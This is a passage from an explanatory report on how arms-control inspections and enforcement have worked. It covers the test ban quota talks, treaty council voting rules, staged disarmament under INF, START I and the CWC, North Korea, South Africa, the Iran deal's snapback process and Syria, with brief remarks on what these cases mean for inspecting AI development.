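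On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, apparently believing that Washington had asked for that number. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov that the United States would lower its demand if Moscow accepted a small quota. The Soviets later claimed that Wiesner had mentioned two or three. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three, felt betrayed when the Americans wanted more, and could not ask his colleagues for another concession. Kennedy had to consider the Senate, and Senator Hubert Humphrey told other delegations that it would never ratify a treaty with only three inspections. Wiesner thought five would be enough.

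Jacobson and Stein doubt that a compromise at five inspections would have produced a full test ban, because Soviet negotiators refused to discuss how inspections would work until the West had accepted their number. The Americans wanted to settle the size of the search area, the membership of the teams and the time allowed. These details could matter as much as the quota. In the example above, if obstruction halved the inspectors' chance of finding proof, seven inspections would expose a single test about 18% of the time, barely more often than three unobstructed ones.

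According to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history, Khrushchev signalled in July 1963 that he would accept a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests. Two years earlier, the US ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had called a partial ban a "slight possibility" in *Memorandum From the Ambassador to the Soviet Union* (1961). The treaty signed in August needed no commission or inspectors because it covers only the atmosphere, outer space and the seas, where other countries could detect most explosions from outside the testing country. Its members monitor one another with their own instruments and may leave on three months' notice. Testing continued underground, where the United States at first tested almost ten times as often as the Soviet Union.

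### How many votes it takes

Later treaties gave the decision to elected councils, whose voting rules differ in how they treat abstentions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours. They must also consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

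The 1996 test ban treaty instead puts the burden on states that want an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 council members must vote for it within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block it by withholding their support (CTBTO, 2023).

| Decision-maker | What it takes to send inspectors | What it takes to stop them | Who gains from an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons council, 41 members | A valid request | 31 votes against | The accuser |
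| Test ban council, 51 members | 30 votes in favour | 22 members who do not vote in favour | The accused |
| IAEA board, 35 members, if it votes on a demand for access | A majority of those voting, or 18 if all vote | A tie or a majority against | Neither |
| Khrushchev's council of three | All three | Any one | The accused |
| Two-country commission working by consensus | Both governments | Either government | Not applicable |

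The last row needs a qualification, because treaties between two countries usually grant the right to a set number of inspections, so their commissions do not vote on each visit. The commissions decide by consensus, so either government can veto changes to the procedures or the settlement of a dispute. The IAEA's staff can also request access without waiting for the board, although they need its support in a serious dispute.

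Suppose the United States accuses China, and both have seats on the council. Neither may vote under either treaty. On the chemical weapons council, that leaves 39 members, and China needs 31 of them to vote against the inspection to block it. The United States therefore needs only nine to abstain or take its side, and it could probably find them among its allies. China would have the same advantage as the accuser if it could also find nine such members.

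On the test ban council, 49 members could vote, and China would need 20 of them not to support an inspection. Its own region has eight seats, but American allies such as Japan or Australia might hold some of them. Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have 26 seats between them, and China would only have to persuade enough of these governments to abstain, not convince them that it was innocent. If the United States were accused, it could start with the nine other members from North America and Western Europe and would need 11 more.

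If a council splits evenly between supporting the accuser, supporting the accused and abstaining, a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead with only 13 votes against it, while a test ban inspection fails with about 16 in favour.

The test ban treaty becomes more favourable to inspectors once they have arrived. They must report within 25 days of the council's approval, and may then continue unless at least 26 council members, a majority, vote to stop them. Drilling, which may be the only way to reach the debris of an underground explosion, needs 26 votes in favour. If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay the costs or suspend its right to request more inspections. These penalties protect honest states from harassment, but they also give a government with an uncertain case another reason not to request an inspection.

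The chemical weapons rule is clearly better for a government that mainly fears cheating, while one that mainly fears harassment or spying would prefer the test ban rule. Neither rule has been tested in a real case. The chemical weapons rule makes an inspection very hard to block, yet it has never led to one, so governments' reluctance to accuse each other seems to be a bigger obstacle than the vote.

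### Who the inspectors are

The test ban negotiators tried to use national quotas to make the staff acceptable to both sides. In 1959 the West proposed that each listening post draw a third of its staff from the Soviet Union, a third from the United States and Britain, and a third from other countries. Moscow accepted the principle but wanted fixed shares within the last third, because otherwise the administrator could fill it with Western allies. The two sides never settled this point. Quotas can reassure governments that their own people will be present, but they also make staff look like national representatives, and they limit the choice of experts.

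Negotiators also have to decide whether the accuser should take part in the inspection. In 1963 the Americans proposed that the nuclear side not being inspected should lead each team and supply more than half of its technical staff. The accuser could then rely on its own experts, but the host would have to admit the people it most suspected of spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps citizens of both states off the team. The accuser may ask to send an observer, and if the host refuses, the final report must say so.

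Hosts can usually also object to individual inspectors. In 1960 the test ban negotiators agreed that a host should learn in advance who was coming and be able to comment. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have 30 days to reject anyone on the OPCW's list of inspectors, but they cannot remove people from the team once they receive notice of an inspection, when an objection could delay the visit.

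A host state can also weaken an inspectorate by rejecting inspectors, without formally closing any site. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. A host can use the same procedure to reject a suspected spy or a good inspector, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it has done.

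Permanent employment reduces a government's hold over inspectors, which is why UN staff replaced UNSCOM's experts on loan. The CTBTO treaty text forbids staff to take instructions from any government and puts competence ahead of geographical balance in hiring. But a lifelong career can leave inspectors out of touch with the industry they inspect. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which brings in new people but forces out experienced ones, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. They expect recruitment to be harder for AI, because inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

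### Control through the budget

A government that cannot veto an inspection may still be able to block its funding. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each section of the test ban budget, which would have let it fund the listening posts but not the inspection teams. The West first proposed approving budgets by majority vote, but in April 1961 it conceded a veto over the total budget, though not over individual sections.

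The 1996 treaty divides costs roughly as the United Nations does, and a member loses its vote once it owes two full years of contributions. A large contributor could withhold almost two years of contributions and still vote. If it paid 22% of the budget, as the United States does for the UN's regular budget, the shortfall could approach 44% of one year's spending. Voluntary contributions are even less secure, because a government can stop them without breaking any rule.

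### How governments have usually chosen inspectors

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a two-day event where about 60 people analysed its records of past agreements. Chennery and colleagues, who found that pairs of countries nearly always inspect each other, also looked at agreements among larger groups.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two countries (61 mechanisms) | Agreements among more countries (38 mechanisms) |
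|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body the treaty creates, or an existing one | 5% | 47% |

The difference makes practical sense because two governments can exchange visits, but 100 members would form 4,950 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a common inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation. In the same data, they found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other examined particular items more closely.

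These figures count mechanisms written into treaties and do not measure whether they worked. A provision that nobody has used counts as much as one in daily use. Several mechanisms may come from the same treaty, so the 99 cases may be less varied than the number suggests. The data also leave out failed talks, including those of 1958 to 1961, so they cannot show which arrangements rivals refused. The number of agreements is uncertain too, since one team counted 31 and the other 33.

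The 1996 test ban treaty, which is open to every country, contains a clause forbidding interference with national technical means. This makes one finding by Andersson Sundén and colleagues look wrong, or at least incomplete. They report that all ten such clauses come from two-country treaties, and that such a clause would be new in an agreement among many states.

They also propose that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, without any government making an accusation. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful patron, but nobody has requested one against an unprotected state either. An automatic trigger would address governments' reluctance to accuse either kind of state. It would also bring back a problem from January 1959, when better earthquake data could have greatly increased the number of inspections on Soviet soil.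 An AI agreement with automatic triggers would probably need an annual limit on inspections, and its members would have to decide which alarms to leave unchecked once they reached it.

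## Who gives up what first

Two rivals may agree on inspectors and voting rules and still argue over who disarms first. The first to disarm is exposed if its rival cheats, and the rival keeps its advantage until it disarms too. Disagreement over the order of stages contributed to the failure of the 1946 plans. Later negotiators often addressed this problem by dividing disarmament into smaller steps that both sides took together.

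### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose two states have 100 weapons each and agree to give up all of them. In a single unverified exchange, a state that cheats keeps 100 weapons while the honest state has none. If they instead destroy ten each at a time, and inspectors check each step before the next begins, a state that cheats in the first step has 100 weapons against 90. The honest state then stops, so the cheat never gains an advantage of more than ten weapons.

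This works only if each step weakens both sides about equally. If one side scraps its oldest missiles while the other scraps its best, the trade is unequal even when the numbers match. The checks must also keep pace with the steps. If the results of the first inspection arrive only after the third step, the edge grows to 30.

No single step in the reductions should give one side a decisive advantage. A lead of ten weapons matters little when one side has 100 and the other has 90, but at the last step it could be decisive if one side has ten nuclear weapons and the other has none. Rivals can therefore halve large forces more safely than they can cut small ones to zero.

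Small steps also do nothing about weapons left out of the first count. A state that declares 100 weapons and hides another 30 can carry out all ten steps as agreed and still have 30 when its rival has none.

### The INF Treaty

Under the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They began with the count. Each listed every such missile and launcher it had on 1 November 1987, and where they were, before either had to destroy anything. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, with this timetable:

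| Time after the treaty took effect | What the two sides had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Update their lists and begin admitting inspectors |
| 90 days | Complete the baseline inspections, which checked the lists |
| 18 months | Finish destroying missiles with ranges up to 1,000 km |
| 29 months | Cut their longer-range missiles to a level that could carry 200 warheads |
| 3 years | Finish destroying the longer-range missiles |
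| 13 years | End inspections |

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Because they started with different numbers, both had to get below the same ceiling and then to zero, rather than trade missiles one for one.

Another clause stopped either side from saving its most threatening missiles for last. During the first 29 months, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a side's remaining longer-range missiles than they had in 1987. In practice this restricted only the United States, because all the Soviet missiles it covered were ballistic. Without the clause, the Americans could have scrapped their slow cruise missiles first and kept the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

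After the baseline inspections, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspectors could go only to listed sites and former sites, so each government had to rely on its own satellites and spies to find missiles hidden elsewhere.

Factories needed closer attention. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched what left it, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to check every vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile as it left the Hercules missile plant. They had much less to look for,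 because the United States no longer assembled any missile that could be confused with a banned one, but their presence made the arrangement reciprocal.

Richter reports in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that both sides had destroyed all the missiles by 1 June 1991, on schedule. The treaty's design helped, but the conditions were also favourable, because each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and a few hidden SS-20s would not have decided a war.

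### START I

The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (START I) of July 1991 covered the long-range weapons that mattered most to both countries, but it required only partial cuts. The US State Department's *START Treaty* gives the final ceilings for each side as 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The warhead ceiling fell in phases, to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. A side that ignored the last phase would have clearly violated the treaty, but having 7,950 warheads against 6,000 would hardly have given it a winning advantage.

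The Americans worried most about the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile. PNND's *START I Treaty* records that the Soviet Union promised in a separate letter to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years. This schedule let the Americans test Soviet intentions each year and kept Moscow from leaving the most important cuts until the end.

Under START I, the two sides again exchanged information before they reduced their weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), which reproduces an American fact sheet, states that they would exchange data on their weapons and bases before signing. Some inspections began soon after the signing, NTI notes, although the treaty took more than three years to enter into force. Each side could therefore check the other's figures for errors while both still had all their weapons. Once the treaty was in force, they exchanged the full set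 of data every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. They also carried out twelve types of inspection and shared the measurements that missiles transmitted during test flights.

The two countries did not have to cut warheads at the same speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* reported that by late 1996 the United States had eliminated 54% of the warheads it had to remove and was ahead of Russia. The United States risked little by being ahead because it still had thousands of warheads and could have paused if Russia had failed to meet a limit. Both countries met the final limits in December 2001.

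### Chemical weapons and missed deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention required each state to destroy a set percentage of its most dangerous chemical weapons by each deadline. A state with a larger stockpile had to destroy more at each stage, so the gap between rivals would shrink. The treaty's drafters called this principle "levelling out". Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. If both had destroyed 45%, the difference would have fallen from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600.

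In practice, both fell far behind:

| Share to destroy | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | Early | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | Early | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | 2023 | 2017 |

None of the six states that then had declared stockpiles met the April 2007 deadline for destroying them. Albania finished less than three months late, South Korea in 2008 and India in 2009. The convention allowed extensions only until April 2012, by which time the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile, Russia 62% and Libya 54%. The other members let these three countries continue with closer reporting, and only Iran voted against this.

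The delays in destroying Russian and American chemical weapons had more to do with money and local politics than with cheating. Russia struggled to pay for its destruction plants, and Americans who lived near the stockpiles opposed burning the weapons. OPCW inspectors monitored the work, so other governments could see what remained. Neither Washington nor Moscow depended on chemical weapons to deter the other. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, before the convention existed, and the United States helped pay for a Russian destruction plant. Rivals would probably be much less patient about a missed deadline for a weapon they feared.

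### North Korea freezes its plants and postpones its past

When North Korea refused the special inspection of 1993, it might already have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and it was building plants that could produce much more. American negotiators dealt with the plants before the plutonium it might already have had.

Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange for new power reactors that would be less useful for making bombs. The two governments signed their agreement the next day, 21 October. The text, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), set out the following order:

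- Within one month, North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants and let the IAEA monitor them.
- Within three months, deliveries of heavy oil to North Korea would begin, and they would rise to 500,000 tons a year.
- Once builders had completed a "significant portion" of the reactor project, but before key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA check how much plutonium it had made in the past.
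- North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete, which the negotiators hoped would be in 2003.

According to KEDO, the consortium in charge of the new reactors, the freeze covered a small working reactor, a partly built reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. Each side held back what the other wanted most. The United States withheld the nuclear parts North Korea needed to run the new reactors, and it could not learn about North Korea's old plutonium until it had paid for years of construction.

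The freeze held at those plants for eight years, and North Korea never completed the two larger reactors. But in October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which the freeze did not cover, and the consortium suspended the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its reactor, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006. Construction of the new reactors had barely begun when the deal collapsed, so North Korea never had to accept the inspection of its past.

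Starting with the plants was reasonable, since they were the larger danger and North Korea had already refused to let inspectors examine its past nuclear work. But the negotiators erred in leaving the plants intact and making the postponed inspection depend on a construction project, which could fall behind for reasons unrelated to plutonium.

### South Africa disarms before telling anyone

South Africa destroyed its bombs before admitting it had built them. It had six simple uranium bombs and material for a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. By early September 1991 technicians had melted down the uranium and returned it to the country's atomic energy corporation. Ten days later South Africa signed a safeguards agreement.

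South Africa's first declaration to the IAEA did not mention its nuclear weapons, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out. Stumpf (1995), who had chaired the dismantling committee, argued that the NPT binds a state only from the day it joins, so South Africa had no duty to disclose the weapons. He had an obvious interest in defending the decision, but South Africa had built the bombs before it joined.

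In 1992 inspectors found that South Africa's uranium accounts did not balance. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), de Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons programme's documents on 17 March 1993. The destruction was finished six days later, and the next day he revealed the programme to parliament.

The inspectors could no longer count the bombs, so they calculated how much highly enriched uranium South Africa could have produced. They compared thousands of the enrichment plant's operating records with the amount South Africa had declared. The waste was the hardest part because, Stumpf explained, more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium contained far more uranium-235 in total than the bomb material did, and South African technicians had never measured them accurately. A small error in measuring the waste could therefore have hidden a large error in the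 estimate of bomb material.

Some weapons records had survived, including logbooks showing how technicians had built each bomb. Inspectors matched the serial numbers on leftover parts to those in the records. But South Africa had kept no records of how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used, or of how it had taken apart its first device. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the evidence was consistent with South Africa's account.

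Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections in South Africa, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that states should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. Kelley notes that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. According to *Lessons Learned from Dismantlement of South Africa's Biological, Chemical, and Nuclear Weapons*, the nuclear programme was the only one of South Africa's secret weapons programmes to undergo international verification.

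Other governments accepted the remaining uncertainty mainly because South Africa was changing. It was ending apartheid, Cuban troops had left Angola, and inspectors could visit every site they asked to see. No rival was waiting for the result before giving up its own bombs. Iraq also destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in secret in 1991, without keeping proper records. When Iraq later told the truth about this, inspectors could not confirm its account and the United States did not believe it.

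### Taking the benefits and stopping

Critics of staged agreements argue that a party can collect the early benefits and then stop. North Korea received oil for years and still had its plants at the end. It could restart its reactor within weeks, but the United States could not take back oil that North Korea had burned. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, both sides destroyed the missiles it covered. Pairing steps that are equally hard to reverse would reduce this problem. So would holding back the largest benefits, as negotiators did in the 2015 agreement with Iran.

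The temptation to cheat also grows as an agreement nears its end. Suppose each of the ten steps is worth 3 to each side when completed, cheating in a step is worth 10, and inspectors always catch the cheat, which ends the exchange. Cheating in the first step would forfeit nine later steps worth 27, so a state complies. By the seventh step, only three later steps remain, worth 9, so cheating is worth more. If both sides foresee this, neither expects any benefit beyond the sixth step, so each has reason to cheat in that step, and by the same logic in every earlier one.

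Smaller steps cannot solve this problem, because nothing follows the last step. Both sides need something else to lose, such as trade or a lasting peace. If each side values this at more than 10, neither side gains by cheating, even in the last step.

The alternative is to ask one party to make its main concessions first, which requires trust that rivals rarely have. Libya went first after December 2003. It let the United States remove its nuclear equipment within months, and the United States then lifted sanctions in stages. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government called the earlier deal a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Gaddafi's programme had been failing, as Kelley notes, so it might never have protected him. But governments deciding whether to disarm first will still take his overthrow into account.

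Rivals do better to make concessions in stages, even though this lets a party stop halfway. If the other side stops, an honest party can stop too, and it will have lost much less than if it had given up everything at the start.

### What nobody can give back

A state that surrenders its weapons still has engineers who know how to build them. Inspectors in South Africa could not stop the country from starting again, but they could make sure that its old parts would not make the work easier. One test in their standard for destruction was therefore whether restoring a part would be any faster or cheaper than making a new one.

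Documents are difficult too, because people can copy them. When Libya handed over its drawings of a nuclear bomb, inspectors could not tell whether it had kept copies. Kelley calls this question impossible to answer. It would also arise with the files that contain a trained AI model.

Knowledge matters more as stockpiles shrink. Suppose one state could rebuild its weapons in six months and its rival would need two years. The difference hardly matters while each has 100 weapons, but once both have none, the first state could have an 18-month monopoly. Disarming in equal steps would therefore leave the first state with an advantage, and inspectors would have to keep watching factories and laboratories long after the last weapon was gone.

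Inspections under the INF Treaty continued until 2001, ten years after the last missile was destroyed. Russia still had the factories and engineers to make new missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

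## What follows a violation

When the United States concluded that Russia had built a missile banned by the INF Treaty, it could complain, impose its own sanctions or leave the treaty. No court or inspectorate could make Russia scrap the missile. Governments face much the same problem under other agreements, because control bodies regularly find violations, sometimes name the culprit and rarely punish it.

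In nuclear cases, finding a violation usually identifies the violator too, since a secret enrichment plant belongs to the government that controls the land. But after a gas attack in a civil war, each side may blame the other, and someone has to work out who was responsible. It is then up to governments to punish the violator, with small exceptions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes one exception, the OPCW's power to suspend a member's rights.

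Even a finding of non-compliance can be political. The IAEA's inspectors report what they have seen, but the 35 governments on its board vote on whether this amounts to non-compliance. If they decide it does, the board reports it to the Security Council.

### The Security Council and its veto

To impose sanctions that bind every UN member, the Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The chance that governments act on a finding through the Council (r in the earlier arithmetic) is therefore close to zero when the violator is a permanent member, and low when it is a close ally of one.

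Iran had no such protector in the 2000s, and the response was still slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. These sanctions came more than four years after the revelation, so they could have stopped a bomb only if breakout took longer than that. By 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of which imposed sanctions.

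### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Its partners were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which set out the following timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
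| October 2015 | The agreement takes effect and Iran starts reducing its programme |
| When the IAEA confirms Iran's first steps | The main UN, EU and American nuclear sanctions end on the same day |
| October 2023 | The EU lifts more sanctions, the US government seeks permanent repeal of its own, and Iran seeks ratification of its Additional Protocol |
| October 2025 | The Council's resolution expires |
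| Ten years after sanctions relief | The limit on the number of centrifuges ends |
| Fifteen years after sanctions relief | The limits on enrichment and on the uranium stock end |

Iran had to make its first cuts before it received any sanctions relief. The IAEA confirmed the cuts on 16 January 2016 (UN Security Council, 2017), and the sanctions ended that day.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could enter the Natanz enrichment plant daily. They would also monitor uranium ore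 concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed its own secret supplies.

The negotiators added a procedure for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first ask for an explanation, with no deadline. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, and Iran then had 14 days to agree with it on a way to settle the matter. If they could not agree, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could together overrule Iran even if Russia and China took its side.

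If Iran still refused, any of the others could start a formal dispute, which would take up to 35 days unless the parties extended it, and then go to the Security Council. Russia or China might have vetoed new sanctions there, so the negotiators agreed on a rule known as snapback. Under this rule, all the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could restore them alone by vetoing that resolution.

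The process would take 89 days (24 + 35 + 30) from the first request for access to the return of sanctions. That would still leave other governments about nine months if the breakout time were a year, but the sanctions would come too late if it were only two months.

Snapback also had two design weaknesses. It was due to expire in October 2025, more than five years before the limits on enrichment, and it could punish only Iran. If Iran complained to the Council that the United States had broken the agreement, the same vote would follow, and the only automatic penalty would be sanctions on Iran. Iran's real remedy for an American violation was therefore to stop complying itself.

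### How the agreement collapsed

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. According to Wasil, the Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much for too little and did not provide for enough inspection. The United States restored its sanctions and faced no penalty for leaving. Iran waited a year, then began exceeding the limits in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

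Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute with Iran under the nuclear deal in January 2020, but within three weeks they extended the talks indefinitely, as Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows. They had lost their majority on the deal's commission when the United States withdrew, which left them and the EU with only four votes. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, the return of UN sanctions on Iran, and most Security Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal.

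On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. According to DW, 19 members voted in favour, three against and 11 abstained. The board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on nuclear sites.

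Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July. A new law required its Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspection, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025). Iranian officials accused the agency of siding with the West and giving Israel a justification for its attack. Parliament said the agency "plays a role in preparing for war and aggression", as quoted in JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns*. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Grossi of suppressing a 2015 acknowledgement that questions about Iran's past work had been resolved, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*.

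The board's vote probably made the attack easier to defend in public, but Israel must have planned such a large operation long before the vote. The charge that inspectors helped to prepare the war is much weaker, because the main plants were already public knowledge and Israel had its own spies. In 2018 its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored the IAEA's access, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the three governments did not think this was enough. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on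 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained.

The resolution fell five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. Reversing the question still mattered, because nine votes would have been just enough to pass new sanctions in the ordinary way, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same count, and the six old resolutions came back into force on the night of 27 September.

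Russia and China deny that snapback happened. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the Russian delegate insisted that there had been no snapback and never would be. The permanent members were still arguing about it in June 2026, when the American delegate accused Russia and China of blocking the sanctions committee's reports, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Snapback restored the legal duty to impose sanctions, but governments still have to stop the cargoes and freeze the accounts. China was buying most of Iran's exported oil, so its refusal to enforce them greatly reduces the cost to Iran.

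The return of sanctions also ended the new inspection arrangement. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran suspended the Cairo agreement but promised to stay in the NPT. Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said the deal required Iran to admit inspectors. Tehran replied that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported.

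By November inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran's last known stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it is enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check it every month, but nobody has done so since June 2025. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but it left other governments knowing much less about the uranium.

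### Is it safe to admit inspectors?

Other governments could conclude from this that nuclear weapons protect a country from attack better than inspections do. Inspectors had been visiting Natanz for more than twenty years when it was attacked. Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 that was under IAEA safeguards. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons, and nobody has attacked it.

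Those cases are a selective sample. Israel also bombed Syria's undeclared reactor, so secrecy is no protection either. North Korea could already shell Seoul before it had a bomb. Japan and Brazil both enrich uranium under inspection, and no one threatens to bomb them. No one bombed Iran's plants while it was keeping to the 2015 limits. When they were bombed in June 2025, Iran had been restricting inspectors for four years and had a large stock of uranium with little civilian use.

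Admitting inspectors is therefore fairly safe for a state if its rivals would tolerate what the inspectors find, but much less safe if the findings would alarm them, because accurate reports may convince them that they must act soon. This is a problem for control bodies, which exist to expose alarming cases.

The danger is greater after an attack. To account for its uranium, Iran would have to tell the IAEA where the surviving stock is while the American president is publicly threatening further strikes. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has asked the agency to make sure nobody discloses or exploits such information, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The worry about leaks is reasonable, because the Associated Press got these details from a confidential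 IAEA report on the day the agency circulated it.

In June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. A visit would settle an important question about Iran's programme but might also give an enemy the plant's coordinates.

Iran may also be using the threat as an excuse to hide material. Its conduct fits either explanation, and only inspections can show which is right. The IAEA has suggested returning in gradual steps, which would limit how much Iran reveals at once. But Iran mainly wants safety from attack, which only the United States and Israel can provide.

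### Naming the culprit in Syria

Syria did have a protector in the Security Council. The OPCW's fact-finding mission there could establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. In August 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for using mustard gas. When Western governments proposed sanctions over the chlorine attacks in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

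Russia then turned against the investigation. On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate on 24 October, two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the attack. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the investigation ended. Russian diplomats complained that the investigators had never visited the town. The investigators had stayed away because they judged the trip too dangerous, but ending the investigation did not improve the evidence.

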